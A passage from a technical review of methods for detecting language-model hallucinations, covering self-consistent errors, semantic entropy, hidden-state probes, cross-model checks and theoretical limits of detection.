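A stricter test used diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps. The detector's only input was the record of those steps for a single answer. The gap was still about 0.1 on all three question sets for one model, LLaDA. For another, Dream, the gap was in the same direction on all three sets but statistically significant on only one. Repeated errors had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 across both models, so they were harder to detect but still detectable.

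### Whether the samples bring out uncertainty

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on how we sample. Suppose one token determines the answer, and the model assigns a probability of 80% to the wrong answer and 20% to the right one. At temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.64/0.68, or 94%, and the chance of 15 wrong answers rises to 40%. With Tan and colleagues' settings, the samples could often all agree even when the model assigns considerable probability to a different answer.

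This may be common. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinated outputs, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20% at that point.

Raising the temperature solves only part of the problem. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that ten samples all had the same meaning on 62% of TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions at a temperature of 0.3, and on 38% at 1.5. When all ten samples agree, the entropy across their meanings is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so the AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Average token entropy, which needs no extra samples, had an AUROC of about 0.60.

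### Why models repeat the same error

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduces, but they didn't test either explanation. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) illustrates misconceptions with the question of what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. A popular false answer is that the seeds grow in the stomach, and a model that has read this often enough may repeat it with confidence. Outdated facts can have the same effect. A model that learned a benefit rate or a minister's name before it changed will probably give the same once-correct answer in every sample. Full Fact's testers saw chatbots present outdated information as current.

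Training data can't be the whole explanation, because one version of a model can repeat the same wrong answer to a question while another version's wrong answers vary. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a medical question that Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version both got wrong, but only the Instruct version consistently gave the same wrong answer. The two versions differ in their post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

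In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions. They called an error confident if the average probability of its tokens was at least 95%. Post-training multiplied these errors by 10 to 35. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. The chat format accounts for part of the increase, but three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when both received the same bare prompts. For each confident error, the researchers then drew ten more answers to the same question. In 68% of cases, the post-trained models named the same wrong person, place or thing every time.

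They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. The 0.51 figure is hard to generalise. Confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' wrong answers, which is too few to lower the AUROC that far if the samples for the other wrong answers disagreed with each other. Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 on three post-trained models of similar size.

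The effect also varies a lot between models. In Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, the share of questions for which all ten sampled answers had the same meaning rose from 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5% for the post-trained version. For post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, it was 5.5% and 1.0%. Liu also followed one model through its training and found a share of 0% before post-training, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. A model trained with a different recipe ended at 0.5%. These shares include both right and wrong answers. Post-training that makes both more consistent raises both s and c, and it harms the detector only if s rises by a larger proportion than c.

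There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and it is less direct. The chain may settle the answer before the model writes it, so the answer shows no uncertainty. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested this on models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the entropy of the answer had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance, while the entropy of the chain had 0.65. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the figures were 0.72 and 0.76, so the answer's entropy can still be informative in a reasoning model.

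*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) restarted chains of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, each from different points. Restarts from points where the model had been confident tended to end in a wrong answer again, while restarts from points where it had been uncertain led to the right answer more often. A detector that resamples only the last few words of a reasoning model's output could therefore find agreement that would disappear if it resampled the whole chain.

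### When right answers vary

Sampling can fail in the opposite direction when a question has several correct answers. If someone asks what happens after eating watermelon seeds, "nothing" and "they pass through your digestive system" are both true, but neither entails the other. Li and colleagues found similar cases in NQ-Open. Asked for the main characteristic of American society after the Second World War, Mistral 7B mentioned economic growth in every answer but added suburbs, consumer culture or political conservatism in some. The answer matched the reference answer, but its semantic entropy was high.

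In the formula, this lowers c. Fewer right answers count as consistent, so false alarms rise and agreement is weaker evidence of truth. A benchmark can avoid much of the problem by including only questions with one short answer, as SimpleQA Verified (Haas et al.) does, but a detector for a public chatbot has to handle whatever people ask.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues tried to make a model's errors vary more between samples by changing the model itself. In a pilot study, about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD had identical text in all ten samples. The share with the same meaning in all ten may be higher.

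Their first method is supervised fine-tuning on several paraphrases of the right answer to each question. The second uses DPO to favour a list of varied phrasings over a list of near-copies. Both methods teach the model to vary its wording but not its facts. They hope that a model that knows the answer will rephrase it, while a model that doesn't will give different answers. After training, the model's answers about the Broncos' uniforms were still wrong but no longer agreed, and included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white.

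For each of three models and three question sets, at least one version of the training improved semantic entropy's AUROC. For Llama on SQuAD, it rose from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. For Llama on NQ-Open, however, most of the gain didn't depend on variety, since ordinary fine-tuning with one answer per question raised the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.745, and the best varied training reached 0.752.

Training sometimes lowered accuracy. On TriviaQA, Llama's fell from 69% to 61% after fine-tuning on paraphrases, though DPO alone left it unchanged. The way answers were labeled may explain some of that drop. Li and colleagues marked an answer correct if it matched the key exactly or if an NLI model classified it as entailed by the key. Valjakka and colleagues found that a similar rule agreed very poorly with human judgments. Such a rule is likely to reject more correct answers once a model has learned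 unusual phrasings.

A larger problem with measuring an existing model this way is that retraining it produces a different model with different errors. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the retrained model's entropy could predict the original model's errors. In five of nine cases, the AUROC was lower than with the original model's own entropy, although they describe the transfer as effective. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.703 instead of 0.778.

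### Checking with a second model

Tan and colleagues left the model alone and brought in another one. Only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore had a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer, and trained a probe on its hidden states. The final score combines the two probes:

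score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 with probes trained on the same question set, and from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 with probes trained on the other set. Unlike sampling from a second model, this method takes only one pass through the verifier.

The improvement seems to come as much from using a more knowledgeable model as from combining two models. On Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone had 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight for the 7B model's probe was zero. Still, combining that probe with each of two 3-billion-parameter verifiers raised the AUROC to 0.836 and 0.845, although neither verifier alone did better than the 7B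 model's probe.

The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and other studies found much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Ding found shared errors even between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as often as expected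 by chance.

Much of the difference probably comes from the form of the questions. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and often one is much more tempting than the others, while an open question about a birth year has dozens. Tan and colleagues also required both models to repeat the error in every sample, which excludes cases where the second model makes the same mistake in most samples but not all.

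Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much a second model can help when both judge the same claim as true or false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, because the 4% expected from independent errors remains.

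Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps catch false claims, using 15 open models from five families. With one type of probe, cross-family pairing reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because the cross-family pairs included some less accurate models. On average, disagreement exposed about 40% of the better probe's errors, and both probes made the other 60%. A more accurate second model therefore helps more than one that merely comes from a different family.

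Some of these shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they have both made an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this minimum covered 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. The count misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent.

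In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) replaced some of a model's own samples with other models' answers to open questions. They usually drew two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one, so the method generated no more text than ordinary sampling. Their uncertainty score is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the whole group. Among the 5% of answers where a model agreed with itself most, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did.

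Adding other models' answers helped most on questions with one right answer. It raised the average AUROC across five models by 0.15 on HotpotQA, but the gains were small on TruthfulQA, where several answers can be right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method can also miss an error if all the models learned it from similar training data.

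## Do internal states record truth, or how an answer was produced?

Tan and colleagues' probes detected self-consistent errors better than chance, although semantic entropy couldn't, so hidden states contain information that repeated answers don't reveal.

That information could be about whether the answer is true, or about how the model produced it, for example by recalling something about the subject or by guessing. Recalled answers are usually true and guesses are often false, so a probe could score well by detecting either truth or recall. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Barack Obama. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may wrongly write that he was born there. The model is drawing on a real association from its training data, much as it does when it recalls a fact. A probe that detects truth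 should therefore flag the answer, but a probe that detects recall would not.

### What a high score can prove

A probe learns whatever separates the hidden states of its training examples into the two labelled groups. If some other property coincides with truth throughout the training data, the probe's score can't show which of the two it has learned. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, gave an example of such a property, "true and contains no negation":

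| Sentence | True? | True and contains no negation? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Tokyo is the capital of France | No | No |
| Tokyo is not the capital of France | Yes | No |

A training set with only the first two kinds of sentence doesn't separate these properties. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the test sentences, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's detector fell to chance, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025). That detector had not learned truth, but the language model might still represent truth in a way that a probe trained on more varied sentences would find. However, each new kind of sentence rules out only the other properties that it separates from truth.

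Aiersilan's synthetic test rules out very few of them. Linear probes scored between 0.998 and 1.00 on its 400 true and false items about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The items are based on only 78 facts, so facts must recur. The split into training and test data balanced true and false items but apparently didn't keep items about the same fact together. A probe could therefore learn in training that "Paris" is right for France and then be tested on the same pair.

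The benchmark also supplied the answers. A model would hardly ever write unprompted that Berlin is the capital of France, so the probe only had to detect text that conflicts with what the model has learned. A model's own errors are harder to detect, because they occur where what it learned favoured the wrong answer or didn't settle the question.

Human labels don't remove the problem. Dubanowska and colleagues re-examined RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether responses were faithful to a supplied text. Its prompts ask for answers to questions, summaries, or prose descriptions of structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the data descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions, and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged every data description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's detector and 0.73 for ReDeEP, a more elaborate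 detector that tracks whether a model relies on the supplied text or on stored knowledge.

The data descriptions all came from prompts in JSON, a data format, and a simple probe could recognise those prompts perfectly from the model's last layer. A detector could therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.7 by recognising the format. Within single tasks, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.64 for answers to questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data descriptions. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. Some signal therefore remained without the format cue, but much less than the overall scores suggested.

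### Probes against output confidence

A probe might also be detecting the model's confidence rather than truth. If it only recovers what the token probabilities already show, there is little reason to read hidden states. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes with token probabilities on four open models and ten datasets. The paper counts any error as a "hallucination", including mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning.

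Orgad and colleagues' main improvement was to train the probe on the hidden state at the exact answer, which they had a language model locate. Earlier probes usually used the hidden state at the last token of the whole response. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", the only part that would make the answer wrong if changed. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability.

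| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

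The probe at the exact answer did best in every column, but on trivia it led by only 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, it tied with the lowest token probability in the exact answer, at 0.82 on trivia.

The third row also limits what we can conclude, because a probe that reads the end of the question, before the model has written anything, scored 0.76 and 0.77 on trivia. This probe can't be checking an answer, so it probably detects whether the question is one the model tends to get right.

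In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) removed most of the influence of output confidence by looking only at answers that the model repeated. The questions come from the FinQA dataset and ask for a figure, such as a percentage change, that the model has to calculate from an excerpt of a company filing. Software marked an answer correct if it was within 2% of the key, allowing for different units. The errors in this study are therefore wrong numbers derived from a supplied document rather than false claims recalled from training.

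Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and kept only the answers that all eight agreed with. Of these, 15% to 23% were wrong, depending on the model. A probe detected these errors with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best score based on token probabilities or P(True). The probe did especially well when the model had read the right figures but calculated wrongly or reversed the sign. The probe also scored higher on a second financial benchmark, but each model gave only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers there, and for two of the three models the probe's advantage could be due to chance.

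Two of Wang's controls show how much of the probes' performance doesn't depend on checking the answer. The first is a copy of the Qwen3 8B model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language or finance. A probe on its hidden states still had an AUROC of 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions, using only surface features of the text. The trained Qwen3's 0.77 is therefore about 0.14 above a sensible baseline, compared with 0.27 above chance, although the pilot set was not limited to unanimous answers. In the second control, a probe on the hidden state from before the model began to answer scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on the unanimous answers. Including the answer added 0.04 for two models and almost nothing for the third.

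Wang's probes detect information that output confidence misses, but most of it is available from the question and the filing. The source of that information hardly matters when choosing which answers to review. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen3's answers that the probe rated most suspect, they would catch 45% of the model's errors, compared with 37% using P(True) and 20% by choosing at random. But a probe that only recognises difficult questions can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

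### Choosing between answers to the same question

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe can detect more than how hard a question is. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. Because all 30 answers are to the same question, a probe that detected only difficulty would do no better than picking at random.

Asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. A majority vote would choose Caerleon, as would nearly any method based on output confidence. Using a probe to choose among the answers raised accuracy substantially on questions like this, where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The gain was also large where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, and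 reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The probe made little difference where the model was already mostly right.

This is the best evidence that hidden states contain information about the truth of a particular answer. The difficulty of the question can't explain the result, and output confidence largely can't either, because the probe often chose an answer that the model rarely gave. But the result doesn't show that the probe could accept the same answers a grader would. Suppose it scores Blaenavon at 0.7 and Caerleon at 0.6, where higher means more likely true. It has chosen correctly, but if it scores a right answer to a more obscure question at 0.5, it has ranked Caerleon, a wrong answer, above a right one. A grader has to compare answers to different questions, and AUROC measures how well it does this.

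A further experiment suggests that repeated errors complicate such comparisons. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the hidden states of a single answer, how a model's 30 answers to a trivia question would be distributed. The probes recognised questions with more than ten different answers at AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, and questions that the model mostly got right at 0.81 to 0.88. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. On Winobias, which tests whether models resolve pronouns by gender stereotype, the range for such errors was 0.79 to 0.90. Repeated errors are therefore harder to recognise in some tasks than in others, and they are hard to recognise in trivia, the closest of these tasks to factual grading.

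### Names and dates in long answers

Tests that use short questions don't cover most of what chatbots write. Obeso and colleagues compared their entity probes with a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, a probe with LoRA adapters had 0.90, and semantic entropy had 0.71. With each method set to flag 10% of the supported entities, the linear and LoRA probes caught 65% and 72% of the unsupported ones, and semantic entropy caught 39%.

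On text that another model wrote, the probes' AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, although the reading model's hidden states can't contain a trace of how the other model produced that text. The probes therefore don't need such a trace to work. They may still be picking up whether the reading model would have recalled the same name or date itself, which is different from whether the text is true. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models, which may contain true details that the reading model never learned.

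The labels can't separate "false" from "unfamiliar" either, because an entity was labeled as hallucinated if a web search found too little information about it. An entity that appears rarely on the web is probably also rare in a model's training data, so a probe that measured familiarity would agree with many of these labels, including some that are wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also point out that many errors connect real entities falsely, without inventing a name or date. For example, "Obama was born in Chicago" contains a real person and a real city. Their probes sometimes flag such errors, but the method doesn't target them.

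In one experiment, a probe stopped Llama 3.3 70B in the middle of suspect answers. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of SimpleQA's questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it more often raised its accuracy on the remaining answers, but stopping it often enough to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also removed about half of its correct answers.

### Errors that come from real associations

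Cheang and colleagues tried to separate recall from truth directly. They took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The facts covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the Obama example, which is about a city, was not part of the test. Software marked answers that matched the database as correct, and a Qwen model judged the rest.

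They then divided the wrong answers according to how much each depended on the person's name. A model passes information from one token to later ones through a mechanism called attention. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the name and measured how far the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities before (p) and after (q) with their average m = (p + q)/2:

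JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

If blocking the name changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If it changes the probabilities of two candidate fathers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.10 nats. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence among correct answers as their threshold. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations and those below it unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's numbers were similar.

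For each type of error, they trained probes on 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROCs for Llama were as follows:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
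| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The probes in the first column scored low even though they had trained on associated errors. For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

The popularity score is the average number of monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. It uses neither the answer nor the model, yet it detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore detect such errors in large part from signs that the model has little information about the person.

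Popularity also affects which errors users are likely to see. For questions about the least popular people, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. If a single probe scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones, its overall AUROC would be 0.89 on Llama's full set of answers, where 16% of the errors are associated. The probe would look good overall but be weak on associated errors, which are common in questions about famous people.

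Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to decline questions they would get wrong. They fine-tuned each model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to one type of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors worked much less well, leading to refusals on only 33% of new questions of that type.

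#### How far the sorting method explains the result

Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their strong dependence on attention to the name. Strong attention from the name is therefore expected in these errors, and it accounts for some of their similarity to correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this and report other checks. Corrupting the hidden states of the name, or of the last token, changed the output strongly for both correct answers and associated errors, and less for unassociated errors. The hidden states of the names were also about equally large for correct answers and associated errors, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors.

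The corruption tests are less independent than they seem, because they too measure changes in the output. When a model gives one name a probability of 90%, its output has more room to change than when it spreads the probability over a hundred names. The threshold therefore tends to select errors that the model made confidently, which would help explain why the probability of the answer did no better than guessing on those errors. The size of the hidden states and the popularity of the person don't depend on the output in this way, so they are better evidence that associated errors involve well-known subjects and something like ordinary recall.

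The low scores may also be partly due to where the probes were placed. The last-token probe used the final layer, and elsewhere in the analysis "last token" means the end of the prompt, before the model has written a name. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact answer, in the middle to later layers. A probe placed there might do better on associated errors, but nobody in these studies tried it.

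Still, the results are reasonably consistent. Probes are good at detecting answers that a model produced without much relevant knowledge. When the model does draw on such knowledge, their signal is weaker, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.69 in Cheang and colleagues' test. Some of that signal could come from the text, since Wang's untrained network reached 0.625 on a separate task.

### Probes on new questions and languages

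If hidden states encoded truth in one general way, a probe trained on trivia could also detect it in other tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but the transferred probes rarely outperformed the best logit-based score. They had mostly learned something that the model's output already showed.

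Their measure also favoured transfer by counting an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, on the grounds that a reversed signal is still informative. A user who has no labels for the new questions wouldn't know to reverse it.

Probes did transfer better between datasets that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all test factual recall. This is more relevant to a factuality grader than the failures on sentiment analysis, where an "error" means misjudging the tone of a film review. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill.

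However, detectors can transfer poorly even between similar tasks. The answers in both of Wang's benchmarks are numbers from company reports, yet training a probe on one and testing it on the other lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually did worse than token probabilities or P(True). Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. RAGTruth's labels concern faithfulness, so a detector trained on them would not necessarily recognise wrong answers. But the detectors also transferred poorly between RAGTruth's own three tasks, which use the same label definition.

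Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, changed the language and kept the questions. They translated 772 TruthfulQA questions into Arabic and trained a small neural network on features of six models' internals, such as how much the hidden states change between layers. GPT-4o labelled the answers. The table gives AUROCs, with the training language first:

| Model | English → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic | Arabic → English |
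|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English worked as well on Arabic answers as one trained in Arabic. It therefore didn't rely on particular English words, but it could still have relied on the model's confidence or recall, which could look alike in both languages. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors did worse than guessing when transferred from English to Arabic or from Arabic to English, so they tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

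Alansari and colleagues also kept the language fixed and changed the questions, using an Arabic benchmark called HalluScore. For four of the six models, detectors trained on the translated TruthfulQA questions did better on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore itself. For all six models, detectors trained on HalluScore did worse on the translated TruthfulQA questions than detectors trained on those questions. The team suggests that HalluScore's questions are more ambiguous and give the detector noisier training examples.

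Broad training data seems to help probes transfer to new subjects. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B on about 25,000 answers covering biographies, court cases, scientific topics, citations and trivia. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on both its usual test set and medical questions from a dataset it had not trained on, and 0.86 on mathematics problems, which were also new to it. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, however many trivia examples they had. The medical result is the most encouraging of these transfer tests for factual grading, but the same web-search procedure labelled both the training answers and the medical ones. If that procedure tends to mark obscure but real entities as hallucinated, a probe that detects obscurity rather than falsehood would transfer just as well.

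## Can a detector learn what is true without human-labelled errors?

Most of these probes were trained on labelled answers. Such a detector can extend human grading to more answers, but it doesn't remove the need for graders, because probes often transfer poorly and a new subject may require new labels. A detector that learned what is true from unlabelled text, or from true statements alone, might not need human graders. True statements are easy to collect because encyclopedias contain millions of them, but somebody has to find and mark errors one at a time.

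Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether such a detector is possible even with unlimited examples and computing time.

### Learning from true statements alone

They describe detection as a game. The detector has a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂ and so on, each of which is the set of statements that would be true in it. One of these worlds, K, is the real one, but the detector doesn't know which. The model under test is a set G of statements that it can produce, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step t:

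1. The detector receives a statement from K. Every statement in K turns up eventually, in any order and possibly more than once.
2. It may ask finitely many questions about whether a statement belongs to G or to one of the listed worlds.
3. It guesses whether the model hallucinates.

The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses after some finite step t* are right. This has to hold for every world on the list, every model and every order of examples, but the detector doesn't have to identify when it has reached t*. Each guess is about the whole model rather than a single answer.

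Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a detector could identify K from the same examples, a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. If a procedure can identify K, detection is easy, because the detector can search the model's outputs for statements outside K. Conversely, a working detector makes it possible to identify K. True examples eventually rule out every candidate world that lacks a true statement, but they never rule out a world that contains all the true statements and some false ones. If we treat each remaining world as though it were a model's output, the detector will eventually flag the ones that contain falsehoods. From some point on, the first world on the list that fits the examples and has no flag is K.

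Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when identification is possible. Each world Lᵢ needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no proper subset of Lᵢ on the list fully contains. Many simple collections fail this test. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the example of all regular languages, a basic family of text patterns in computer science.

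Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with whole numbers as statements. World Lᵢ contains the multiples of i, and the real world is L₂, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does. All the even numbers the detector is given also fit L₁, which contains every whole number, so the multiples of 3 would be true there. No finite set of true examples can therefore prove that 3 is false.

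Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly conclude that no detector can succeed on this list of worlds. A detector can be right in the limit without proof. It can guess that the real world contains the multiples of g, the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. If the examples are 8, 12, 6 and 2, g falls from 8 to 4 to 2 and then stays there. The detector then only has to check for outputs that g doesn't divide. In Angluin's terms, the number i by itself is a tell-tale for Lᵢ.

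The theorem still holds, and a different list shows why. Suppose the true statements are either all the even numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the model produces every even number. The model then hallucinates if there is a limit, but not otherwise. An adversary shows the detector the number 2 repeatedly until it reports a hallucination. A working detector must eventually do so, because the true statements could be just {2}. The adversary then repeats 4 until the detector reports a hallucination again, which it must because the true statements could be just {2, 4}. The adversary then moves on to 6, and so on. The full sequence contains every even number, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector reported a hallucination infinitely often.

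### What labelled errors add

In a second version of the game, the detector sees every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection in the limit is then possible for every countable list of worlds. In Karbasi and colleagues' proof, whenever a statement arrives labelled "false", the detector checks whether the model produces it and reports a hallucination if so. If the true even numbers stop at 10, the detector catches a model that produces 12 by the time 12 arrives.

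They present this as theoretical support for expert feedback, but their rule doesn't generalise from the labels. It flags a model only after somebody has labelled one of that model's own falsehoods. An older theorem of Gold's does allow generalisation. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, a learner that sees every statement with its label can identify the real world in any countable list of possible worlds. After finitely many labels, it could then judge statements that nobody has labelled yet. Neither result gives the number of labels needed, and both assume the labels contain no mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave both problems open.

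### Worst cases and useful signals

The impossibility result applies to a much stricter task than most detectors attempt. A detector that guessed wrong once in every thousand steps, forever, would fail. A single false statement also makes the whole model count as hallucinating, and today's chatbots are already known to hallucinate by that standard. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could tell when the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold, which is closer to what a benchmark measures.

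They argue that their simplifications, such as unlimited computing time and error-free examples, favour the detector, so the real task must be harder. But the game leaves out information that real detectors use. The set G contains the statements a model can produce, but not how often it produces them, how confidently, or with what hidden states. Semantic entropy, for example, often predicts errors without truth labels. This is consistent with the theorem, because a signal can predict errors on average without ever giving a conclusive answer.

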